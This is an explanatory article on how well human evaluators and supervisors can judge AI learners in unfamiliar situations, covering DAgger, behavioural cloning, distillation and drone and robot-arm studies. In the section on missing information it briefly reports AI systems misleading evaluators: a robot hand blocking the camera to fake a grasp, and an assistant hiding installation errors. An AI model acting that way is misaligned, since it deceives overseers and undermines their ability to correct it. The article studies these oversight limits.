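# Human evaluators judging AI behaviour in situations outside their own experience

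## What the evaluator is asked to judge

Developers train AI systems partly on the judgement of people who show a system how to do a task, correct it while it works, rate its output or approve the finished result. People also oversee AI systems by judging whether they are fit to use or have to stop. Both training and oversight depend on the person knowing what good behaviour looks like in the situation at hand. Most of that knowledge comes from doing the task or watching others do it, and it has gaps because competent people spend little time in situations that their skill helps them avoid. An AI system acting on its own can end up in those situations.

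*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a 420-gram quadrotor helicopter with one cheap camera that was taught to fly through woodland by imitating a human pilot. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed and height, so the software only had to choose how fast to move left or right. The pilot flew first, and the software learned to match camera images to the pilot's commands. But pilots avoid trees fairly early, and the recordings consisted mostly of straight flights with trees off to the side. The software copied the pilot imperfectly, and its mistakes left the drone heading directly for a tree, "closer than the human ever was". No recording contained the hard turn it then needed. Ross and colleagues therefore let the drone fly under its own control while the pilot used a joystick to indicate the right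 command for each scene it came to, including how to get out of positions that a good pilot does not get into. In this training method, called DAgger, the software recorded the pilot's commands without carrying them out.

The learner is the AI system that people train or oversee, in this case the drone's software. A state is the situation the learner is in at one moment. The drone's state consisted of the view ahead, its sideways drift and its recent commands. A policy is the rule by which a learner or a person chooses an action in each state. The drone's very simple policy multiplied each measured feature of the state by a learned weight and added the results to get a sideways speed.

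An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of the learner's behaviour is used to train, correct or approve the learner. A supervisor is an evaluator who can do the task and supplies the correct actions, as the pilot does. Someone who watched the flight video and said it looked dangerous would be an evaluator but not a supervisor. An unfamiliar state is one that the evaluator has rarely or never encountered while doing the task.

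### What each kind of feedback requires

The pilot's joystick commands were action labels, which specify what the learner should have done in a given state. This feedback is demanding to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a classification of feedback types, says the person has to imagine a future in which some other action leads to a better outcome. A less demanding version asks only for a direction, "more" or "less". *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) describes the advantage of this version as requiring the person to know how a change in the action affects performance, but not exactly how to act. The drone pilot likewise found it easy to choose left or right, but hard to judge the size of the turn without seeing the drone respond.

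In an intervention, the supervisor takes control from the learner while it acts. Most current methods for robots leave the timing to the human, who steps in when, for example, the robot enters an unsafe region, according to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). The supervisor therefore has to notice a problem in time and be able to correct it. Formal treatments tend to take the noticing for granted. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) represents it as a function G(s, a), which equals 1 when action a is suboptimal in state s, and assumes that the human teacher can assess this. A supervisor may not be able to do so in a state they have never met. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also raises the possibility that training treats the absence of feedback as agreement, in which case a supervisor who doesn't recognise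 a problem is counted as approving of the behaviour.

Evaluators who rate or compare behaviour do not have to act themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each, and were asked which clip was better. Their answers trained a reward model, which predicts how people would score new behaviour, and the learner then practised with those predictions as its reward. The method was meant for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

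The literature generally presents evaluation as a light burden. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) ranks passive watching as the smallest challenge for the person, because it does not require the ability to demonstrate the task. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* goes a little further, stating that the person needs only the ability to evaluate performance, not task expertise. It is not obvious that people can always evaluate performance without such expertise. Almost anyone can tell a backflip from a fall, but telling a safe approach to a tree from an unsafe one, half a second before it matters, may well require flying experience.

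Approval of finished work gives a single verdict on a whole task, such as whether a software agent has solved its assigned problem. The evaluator does not have to know which steps were right, so the verdict is easy to give. It is hard to learn from, though, because it does not identify which step made the result good or bad. The evaluator also needs a standard for a good result, and must be able to tell from the result whether it meets that standard. A program can run correctly when the evaluator approves it and still contain a fault that appears months later.

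Evaluators need less and less skill at the task as feedback moves from action labels to approval, but they may still need just as much experience of the situation.

### Three ways to lack experience

Sometimes the evaluator has never seen the situation. The pilot looking at a trunk from too close is the example, though Ross and colleagues could observe only that such positions were missing from the demonstrations. A pilot with years of flying may well have hit a tree before. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and it depends on what a person has experienced, which a training set records only in part.

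An evaluator may also have seen a situation many times without ever having acted in it, as sports judges often have. *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, a review of research on decisions in sport, describes a study by Pizzera in which regional gymnastics judges rated videos of a balance beam skill. All of them knew the scoring rules, but those who could perform the skill themselves were better at rating it. A later study of gymnastics judges found no such difference.

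Basketball studies disagree in a similar way. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, describe an earlier experiment by Aglioti and colleagues in which players predicted the outcome of free throws sooner and more accurately than coaches and journalists, who watch basketball for a living. In Li and Feng's own experiment, with 88 men, college players predicted better than non-athletes only when the ball was already approaching the basket, by 71% to 59%. This experiment is a weaker test of whether playing teaches more than watching, because the non-athletes were not practised watchers either. Together, these studies make it plausible, but far from certain, that acting teaches something watching does not.

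In the remaining case, which is harder to see from outside, an evaluator can follow every step of what the learner did and still have no standard for a good result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists this among the obstacles to human feedback, noting that a person might work out every relevant feature of a course of events and still be unable to judge its value. Suppose an AI system draws up a railway timetable on a principle that no railway has used. A manager can check each departure and see that some villages lose their last train while freight gains three hours a night. But the manager has no earlier timetable of that sort, with a record of how it turned out, to judge this one against, and more time with the document would not help much.

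### New to the evaluator or new to the learner

When engineers worry about unfamiliar situations, they usually mean situations unlike the learner's training data. A situation can also be unfamiliar to the evaluator, and either kind of unfamiliarity can occur without the other.

Ross and colleagues tested their drone in a separate patch of woodland where the learner had never trained, though the setting was ordinary to the pilot. The drone flew 100 metres without a crash. A larger case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over, blocking junctions, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Human drivers know to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk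 in emergencies* (2025) also criticises the cars, saying such lights should have been routine for them.

The cars did have the rule. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that the cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, but that a car would occasionally "request a confirmation check". The learner had therefore encountered single dark signals before, but not an outage on that scale. Anyone answering one of those requests, however, was looking at a familiar kind of junction.

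The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues show the reverse, a situation familiar to the learner but new to the evaluator. Learners of this type need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learners' behaviour. By the end of training, a learner had moved through the positions of a backflip many times, while no evaluator had ever moved that body. Some of the robots have bodies so unlike a human one that nobody could easily demonstrate anything with them. The drone falls between these cases, because its first approach to a trunk was new to both learner and pilot, but after a few rounds of training such approaches were new only to the pilot.

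A learner that asks for help when it is unsure will not ask in a situation that is familiar to it but unfamiliar to the evaluator. Methods that choose what to show evaluators have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and selected the clips on which the models disagreed most. This disagreement measures the models' uncertainty but not the evaluator's.

### Difficulty, fatigue and missing information

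People also misjudge for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sorts oversight errors by cause, including lack of time, attention or care, incomplete information, and the difficulty of some tasks. It doesn't list unfamiliarity as a separate cause, and unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with the causes it does list.

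Fatigue is the easiest to separate, because rest cures it. Missing information is a fault in what reaches the evaluator. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, and the evaluators, who saw only a flat image, believed it was grasping the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a software assistant that hides error messages during an installation, so the user sees no errors and assumes it succeeded. Long experience of installing software would not reveal those messages. In the drone study, too, thin branches often did not show up in the low-resolution video, so the pilot could not label them.

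Judging can be hard even when the evaluator has complete information and the task is familiar. *Open Problems* cites an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of written passages. They had unlimited time, and most people have been reading and summarising since school, yet they missed over half of the critical errors. Judging can also be easy in an unfamiliar situation. The drone's position in front of the tree was unfamiliar, but the choice between left and right was easy.

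Lang and Forré's mathematics helps to keep these causes apart. They suppose that a person values a course of events by its features, such as "the drone stayed clear of trees". The true value is a sum over features, each feature's actual strength times its worth to that person. An evaluator who sees only an observation o has to put beliefs in place of the actual strengths:

score(o) = Σ believed strength of feature × worth of feature

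The label error is the gap between the label the evaluator gives and the one the same evaluator would give with full knowledge. If the worths are right, it comes to

error = Σ (believed strength − actual strength) × worth

When information is missing, o leaves out something the person needs to form correct beliefs. When the task is difficult, o contains everything needed, but the person cannot work out the features from it. Unfamiliarity can affect the beliefs too, if a person who learned to read one range of situations reads a situation outside it the same way. It can also affect the worths, as with the railway manager, and then the second formula no longer captures the whole error. Lang and Forré's model has no term for experience, so it can represent such an error but does not predict where one will occur.

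Much depends on whether errors are random or systematic. Random errors average out over repeated labels: a pilot turns too hard in one frame and too gently in the next. Systematic errors do not, as when a pilot turns too hard every time. Christiano and colleagues assumed a mixture of ordinary noise and blind guessing. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, and the person answers at random 10% of the time, then

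P(person prefers clip 1) = 0.9 × exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) + 0.05

Under this formula, people disagree with the model more often when two clips are close in value, which is sensible. But the 10% stays the same whether a robot is walking across a flat floor or has twisted into a posture no evaluator has seen before.

This simplification may do little harm. A pilot who has never been so close to a trunk still understands how the drone moves and what a collision is, and that general knowledge may carry over. But much of a pilot's skill may consist of responses to scenes met hundreds of times, and may be of little use elsewhere. Worse labels also may not necessarily produce a worse learner, since training can dilute some mistakes and amplify others. The questions to answer are therefore how much worse human judgement gets in unfamiliar states, why, and whether the loss is large enough to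 matter for training and oversight.

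## Why learners reach situations their supervisors avoid

The drone first learned by behavioural cloning, which trains a learner to copy a supervisor's recorded actions. Engineers then usually test the learner on recordings they held back from training. It can do very well on this test and still fail in use, because the supervisor's actions also led to the situations in those recordings. In use, the learner's own actions determine what it encounters next.

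*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives two examples from video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. A learner trained to imitate the person kept falling off however many laps its training data included, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The learner often got stuck right against an obstacle because no demonstration covered that position.

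Mistakes can also feed back through the learner's inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that uses its previous action as an input. A driver who is braking will usually still be braking a moment later, so the rule "brake if you were just braking" predicts the recorded actions almost perfectly. But if the car brakes by mistake, the same rule keeps it braking.

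### How a small error grows

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). J(π) is the total cost to expect from a policy π over the whole task, and π* is the supervisor's policy. The learner's error rate, ε, is the probability that its action differs from the supervisor's, averaged over the states that the supervisor visits. For behavioural cloning, the worst case is

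J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One T is the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the entire task. This can happen to a learner that always gets the first step wrong but would make no other mistake in the supervisor's states. Its average error over 100 steps is only 1%, but if it can never recover, it loses every step. If mistakes are instead equally likely at every step, and still irreversible, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the learner loses about 37 steps on average. In many real tasks it would recover and lose far fewer.

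For DAgger, under conditions described below, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, plus a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. If the supervisor can undo any mistake in one step, u is 1 and the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If recovery takes five steps, both are 5. Some mistakes spoil the rest of the task no matter who is in control, so u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning then disappears.

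### DAgger step by step

DAgger lowers the error rate in the learner's own states by collecting labels there. It works as follows:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and a first learner trains on the recordings.
2. In each later round i, the supervisor and the learner share control. At every step the system carries out the supervisor's action with probability βᵢ, and otherwise the learner's.
3. The supervisor gives an action label for every state that came up in the round, including those in which the learner was in control.
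4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds, the developer keeps the learner that performs best in validation.

The mixing parameter β, which sets the supervisor's share of control, starts at 1 and then either shrinks gradually or drops straight to zero, as long as its average over the rounds approaches zero. Sharing control reduces the time early learners spend in states that a better learner would never reach, where labels are largely wasted. In the Mario experiment, a learner in sole control from the second round filled much of its early data with Mario stuck in one place. Halving β each round instead let the supervisor free him now and then, and he got slightly further on average, 3,030 units against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Reducing β by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably. A high β keeps the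 data close to what the supervisor knows, but it only postpones the unfamiliar states, because the learner will eventually have to act alone.

In the kart game, β dropped to zero after the first round. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, a training method whose average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a learner that can fit the combined labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that the improved bounds depend on these assumptions and do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

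### The supervisor has to be right everywhere

DAgger also assumes that the supervisor can give the right answer for every state the learner visits. This assumption is easy to miss because it appears only in the notation, where the data are pairs (s, π*(s)), one for each visited state s.

This assumption was reasonable for Mario, because the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each button press would lead to. It could judge a position right against an obstacle as easily as any other. The kart's supervisor was human, but even someone who rarely leaves the track can probably judge easily how to steer back towards the middle. A drone pilot looking at a tree trunk from too close has neither advantage. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) criticise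 earlier work, including DAgger, for assuming that the expert can provide confident labels everywhere.

The guarantee partly accounts for a weak supervisor. Since u measures the damage from a mistake when the supervisor takes over, a supervisor who cannot recover from unfamiliar states makes u large and the guarantee weak. But u only reflects what the supervisor would do in control, and retrospective labels may differ from that. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, expected human labels to get worse when the person is not fully in control. The learner would then be copying a policy that nobody has carried out, and the supervisor's own record, J(π*), would be weak evidence of how well that policy works.

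A simple example, with numbers invented for illustration, gives an idea of the possible scale. Suppose the labels are wrong 1% of the time in familiar states and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the learner spends 20% of its time in unfamiliar states. The average label error is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

A learner that copies the labels perfectly will make about 7 mistakes in 100 steps, 6 of them in unfamiliar states. These mistakes would not show up in the training statistics, because training compares the learner's actions with the labels rather than with the right actions, so its training error is zero.

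The share of time the learner spends in unfamiliar states also depends on the labels, because wrong labels there prolong each stay. Suppose that only correct actions return the learner to familiar states, and that it leaves them as often as before. If the label error in unfamiliar states doubles to 60%, each stay there lasts 75% longer. The learner then spends about 30% of its time in unfamiliar states, and the average label error rises to about 19%, almost three times the original figure.

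### Random and systematic label errors

More data can correct random errors but not systematic ones. If a supervisor choosing between two actions in a given state is wrong 30% of the time, independently on each occasion, a learner that follows the majority of fifteen labels will be wrong only about 5% of the time. If the supervisor instead misreads 30% of unfamiliar states and gives the same wrong answer for them every time, all fifteen labels for each state agree, and the learner is still wrong in 30% of the unfamiliar states. For graded actions such as the size of a turn, averaging n independent labels divides the typical random error by √n but leaves a systematic error unchanged.

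Averaging also requires repeated labels for the same or similar states, and unfamiliar states may come up too rarely for that.

Sekhari and colleagues' own method deals with random error. They treat the expert's label as a random draw and define the expert's margin in a state as the probability of the most likely label minus that of the next most likely. In the left-or-right example the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it would be zero for an expert who was guessing. They need a large margin only in the states that a noiseless version of the expert would visit, so the expert may be unsure in the states where the learner ends up. They also prove that interaction can matter a great deal when the expert is noisy, because learning from demonstrations alone can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. However, their model defines the right action as the expert's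 most likely label, so it cannot represent an expert whose most likely label is wrong.

### Can the learner do without these labels?

People need to label unfamiliar states only if demonstrations are not enough. Spencer and colleagues argue that whether demonstrations are enough depends on whether the learner can represent the supervisor's policy exactly and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach.

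When the learner can represent the policy, Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting plenty of demonstrations and cloning them. When it cannot, but the supervisor visits every relevant state at least occasionally, a simulator can make up for the lack of interaction. They measure coverage with C, an upper bound on the ratio of how often the learner visits any state to how often the supervisor does. If the pilot spends 4% of the time close to trees and the drone 20%, C is at least 5. The extra cost of plain cloning is then at most TCuε, or 5 in the running example with u = 1. Their method removes the factor C by using the simulator to give more weight to the demonstrations the learner most needs. They consider an interactive supervisor unavoidable only when the learner cannot represent the policy and the supervisor never visits some of the relevant states. This is awkward for human supervision,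 because the learner then needs labels for states the supervisor has never been in.

Later work has strengthened the case for cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the supervisor's action. If the learner can represent the supervisor's policy, and that policy always chooses the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

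extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of possible total costs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. In the running example R equals T, so the cost grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger. The argument relies on the fact that the learner and the supervisor go through the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and demonstrations are enough to estimate it. Without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can do better. The supervisor here only has to perform the task, and never has to label an unfamiliar state.

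Experiments with language models support this. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of an expert derived from the same base model, so the learner could certainly represent it. Cloning matched the expert on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, and interaction improved neither accuracy nor training speed. When the learner could not represent the expert, cloning fell well short. Zhang and colleagues prove that interaction can then help even in a single-step task, where errors cannot accumulate. They require the expert's signal to agree with the true reward, or to deviate from it only in ways the learner cannot reproduce, which is a milder condition than being right everywhere.

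Robots may need interaction even where language models can do without it, because a robot can hardly ever reproduce its expert's steering angle exactly, whereas a language model can choose the same word as its expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. More complex policies can avoid this, for instance by committing to several actions at a time. In unstable systems, though, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can avoid it in every case. Cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough, which requires a supervisor who strays from the ideal path and corrects the deviation. Such a supervisor would have some experience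 of the states the learner gets into.

Interaction may also be worthwhile when it is not strictly necessary. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure cost per labelled state instead of per complete run. By this measure, their interactive method has a better guarantee than cloning as long as an interactive label costs much less than R/u times as much as a demonstrated action. With R = 100 and u = 1, an interactive label could be ten times as expensive and still be worth it. On several simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. They also propose a hybrid, which discards every policy that contradicts the existing demonstrations and then collects labels one state at a time. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone. But Li and Zhang assume that the expert returns the right action in any state,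 so in their model an unfamiliar state can make a label more expensive but not less accurate. The expert in their experiments was a trained neural network.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a further benefit of letting a learner query the expert along its own path. The learner needs to represent only how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards, which may be much simpler than representing the expert's full policy. They prove that demonstrations alone cannot provide this benefit in general. They, too, assume that the expert can answer in any state the learner reaches.

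### A test with AI supervisors

Language model developers now often use on-policy distillation, a procedure very similar to DAgger, with another model as the supervisor. A small student model writes an answer, and at each point a larger teacher model gives the probability that it would have written each possible next word. The student's answer therefore determines the states, and the teacher labels them. Developers can check fairly easily whether the teacher is competent in those states by having it finish the problem from any point in the student's answer.

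*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how often a teacher model could reach the right answer from a student model's partial solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions by the student, cut each at up to eight points, and had the teacher finish it 16 times from each point. From the correct solutions, the teacher succeeded at least 93% of the time, wherever the solution was cut. On 85 problems that the student got wrong but the teacher could usually solve alone, the teacher's success rate fell from 82% at the start to 29% at the last cut. About a third of all the labels in training came at points from which the teacher rarely reached the right answer.

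Many of these errors were systematic, so asking the teacher again would often produce the same mistake. At the start, 8% of the teacher's failures ended in the same wrong answer as the student's, and by the last cut half of them did. The teacher could still criticise, and between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were genuine, whether or not it could continue correctly from that point. The test did not measure how many errors it missed. Human supervisors may behave differently, because a language model labels a state by continuing the text in front of it and may go along with an error that would make a person stop.

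Other studies find the same decline. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) criticises current methods for treating the teacher as a "static oracle" whose quality does not depend on what the student writes. In its experiments, training on longer answers helped up to about 9,000 words or word fragments, made little further difference at 16,000, and hurt at 39,000. To address this, *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's labels only for the first 20% of each answer, so the student gets no direct guidance in the states where the teacher is least reliable.

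A teacher's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well it can continue from a student's work. The teacher in Zu and colleagues' experiment solved 85.8% of the test problems alone, but did progressively worse the more of the solution the student had written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that accuracy measured in the usual way can hide weaknesses in the states where the teacher has to give labels. The teacher's confidence does not consistently show which labels to trust either.

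## Labelling recorded behaviour compared with demonstrating the task

Unlike AI teachers, human supervisors depend on seeing a drone respond as they steer it. In retrospective labelling, the learner stays in control and the person never sees the labels take effect. The labels may therefore be worse than the same person's steering, even in states the person knows well. Measuring how unfamiliarity affects human labels requires separating its effect from that of the missing feedback.

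### Steering a drone that does not respond

Ross and colleagues found that once their drone flew itself, the pilot labelling its flight often commanded turns that were too hard. Someone in control eases off the joystick on seeing the drone begin to turn, but the labelling pilot had no such cue on the screen. The error was systematic, so more labels would not have fixed it. They warn that performance can fall quickly once the learner starts to copy such commands. To help the pilot, they added a vertical line to the camera picture that moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go. They report that the pilot's commands improved, but give no measurement of the improvement.

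The pilot also reacted late, because he had to respond to what the drone did rather than what he expected it to do. If his reaction takes half a second, a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres before he responds, so the software pairs each command with a picture taken 75 centimetres too far along. Ross and colleagues instead let the pilot label a recording played at a third of its real speed, which reduces the error to 25 centimetres.

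For safety, the pilot could take over or force a landing before a crash, so the training data left out the moments closest to a collision. These are probably the states the pilot knew least about. DAgger's guarantee still holds without this data, as long as the software can learn a policy that avoids those states.

The method worked all the same. In an indoor arena with plastic trees, the pilot no longer had to step in after three rounds of training. Outdoors, after the first round, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view, and after later rounds it rarely did. Ross and colleagues measured how far it flew on average before a failure in two areas, a park and a dense wood:

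| | Park | Dense wood |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Drone, all failures | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Drone, leaving out foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Human pilot | over 220 m without hitting a tree | about 80 m |

Much of the gap between drone and pilot had little to do with labels. In the park, 29% of the failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view, and another 32% involved branches and leaves that were hard to see. In the dense wood, the drone got slightly worse after the second round, the first to include labels for its own flying, then improved markedly after the third. The dip could be due to bad labels or to chance.

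With a direction line and slow replay, a pilot's labels can be good enough to train a useful controller, as these flights show. The flights do not show that labelling is better than demonstrating, because each round increased the amount of data as well as adding a new kind, and Ross and colleagues did not train a drone on an equal amount of ordinary piloting.

### Ten students and a cluttered table

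*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared labelling recorded behaviour with demonstrating the task. A robot arm that could rotate at its base and extend had to push one of four clustered objects away from the rest. It succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 centimetres or more from the centres of all the others. A deep neural network controlled each movement based on an image from an overhead camera.

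Ten students who were familiar with robotics, but not with the training methods under test, each trained the robot in two ways. They watched a trained robot do the task, practised both kinds of teaching, and then gave 20 demonstrations by remote control with a game controller. Starting from these 20 demonstrations for both methods, they gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 runs by the robot, in two batches of 20 with retraining in between. Half the students began with one method and half with the other. To label a run, a student watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved, while an overlay showed the size of the movement.

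Both methods therefore used 60 trajectories per student. On 30 new arrangements of the objects, the robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on retrospective labels about 40%. Labelling taught the robots less even though the students had slow replay and a picture of their own command, the two aids that helped the drone pilot.

Laskey and colleagues then looked for the reason in two places. They compared each network's movements with human commands in ten trajectories kept out of training. The networks trained on demonstrations were off by an average of 2.1 millimetres and 0.5 degrees, and those trained on labels by 3.4 millimetres and 0.8 degrees. These errors are large, since a single command could be at most 10 millimetres or 1.5 degrees. Laskey and colleagues call the difference statistically significant and suggest that the corrective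 movements were more complex and harder to learn. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than that suggests. If the two averages are treated as independent, the gap in millimetres is only about 1.3 times its standard error, although a comparison within each student might be more precise.

The higher error on held-out trajectories could also have come from poor labels, because those trajectories were labelled retrospectively too. If the labels were erratic, even a network that had learned the right movements perfectly would have shown a high error. The test does not distinguish between poor labels and a right action that is hard to learn.

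### What the correlation check measures

In the other test, which checked the labels directly, five of the students drove the robot through the task five times each and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. Squaring these figures shows that one set predicts 36% of the variation in the other for rotation, but only 5% for extension.

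The students had driven these trajectories themselves a short while before, so this result shows what people lose when they are not in control. It is not evidence about how well they label unfamiliar states, but it does show that people can label poorly even in familiar ones. One possible reason, given by Laskey (2018) in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, is that people who demonstrate a task keep adjusting their commands to the effect they see, while people who label may get the size of a movement badly wrong without noticing.

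The correlations may be unreliable even as a measure of lost control. The students drove with a game controller and labelled with a mouse, so the correlations may partly reflect the change of device. If a student extended the arm at a nearly constant speed, there was little variation to predict, and the correlation could be low even if the errors were small. There is also no baseline for how closely a person's second drive through the same scene would match their first.

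A correlation also fails to detect the problem the drone pilot had, since a student who labelled every turn at exactly twice its proper size would still score 1. The calculation pooled all five students, however, so differences in scale between them would lower the correlation. The figures mainly show that the labels and the driving were inconsistent. They do not show whether the students tended to overshoot, so they do not establish how much of the error would average out over more labels.

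### Three causes of poor retrospective labels

Three different things can go wrong when a person labels a learner's run.

- **No feedback from one's own action.** The person cannot see what a command would do and so cannot correct it. This happens in every state, familiar or not, and it should disappear if the person takes the controls in the same state.
- **Harder recovery actions.** Getting out of a bad position can take a more complicated movement than doing the task properly. A robot arm that has pushed past the objects has to back off and change direction. Such an action is harder for the person to work out and also harder for the learner to copy, and it stays hard for someone who has done it many times.
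- **Lack of experience.** The person has rarely or never been in the state and does not know what works there. This should shrink with practice in such states, whoever is in control.

The students' 60% and 40% reflect all three. Labelling took away feedback and put the robot into positions that needed awkward recoveries, and a student who had only pushed objects apart successfully had probably met few of those positions. It also changed the input device and where the data came from. After 20 demonstrations the robot was still poor and spent much of its time in parts of the table that a competent robot would never visit. Sharing control would have reduced that time, but Laskey and colleagues note that it cannot be combined with slowed-down video, because a person's input cannot change what happens in a recording.

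The lack of feedback is the only factor tested separately, in the correlation check, but the change of device makes the result harder to interpret. The held-out errors were meant to reveal difficult recoveries, but they also reflect erratic labelling. The design does not vary the labellers' experience.

A study could separate the effects of feedback, experience and difficulty. Experimenters could record bad positions that a learner gets into and use a planner to find the right action in each. People would label some positions and take the controls in others. They would then practise getting out of half of the positions and repeat both tasks. The difference in error between labelling and driving would measure the value of feedback. How much more people improved in the practised positions than in the rest would measure the value of experience. Any error that remained when they drove from practised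 positions would be due mostly to difficulty.

### Learning can fail when every label is right

The learner can also do badly when the supervisor makes no mistakes. Laskey and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot moves down a tree, choosing left or right three times. The learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". At every fork the supervisor names the better branch, which is left at the top and throughout the left side of the tree, and right throughout the right side. A robot that chooses left at the top still slips to the right side with probability μ, which is at most 1/4, while one that chooses right always goes right.

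A robot that always goes left agrees with the supervisor throughout unless it slips, in which case it makes two mistakes. A robot that always goes right makes one mistake, at the top, and is then correct. The expected numbers of mistakes are

always left: (1 − μ) × 0 + μ × 2 = 2μ, or at most 0.5

always right: 1

"Always left" is therefore the better policy. The learner picks whichever direction has more labels. A supervisor's demonstration contains three lefts if there is no slip, and one left and two rights if there is. With μ = 1/4, a demonstration averages 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, so with enough demonstrations cloning learns "always left".

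DAgger begins with m demonstrations, and the supervisor then labels the learner's own runs. If k of the demonstrations slipped, the data contain 3m − 2k lefts and 2k rights. When k is more than three quarters of m, rights are in the majority and the learner goes right. On every run from then on, the supervisor correctly labels the first choice "left" and the other two "right". This adds two rights for each left, so the majority for "right" grows and the learner never recovers, however many labels it gets.

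Laskey and colleagues liken this to a racing car that takes a muddy track instead of the paved road. The supervisor objects once, at the fork, and then gives good advice on how to drive through mud. There is much more of this advice, so it outweighs the objection in training. This does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the data it has collected, because most of those data come from after the wrong turn.

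The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it is common. With μ = 1/4 and a single demonstration, the learner gets stuck from the start with probability 1/4. With three demonstrations the probability falls to 1/64, and with 20, the number the students gave, it is less than one in a million. The failure also depends on the learner being too simple to represent the rule "go left at the top and right on the right-hand side". A learner that could represent this rule would fit every label.

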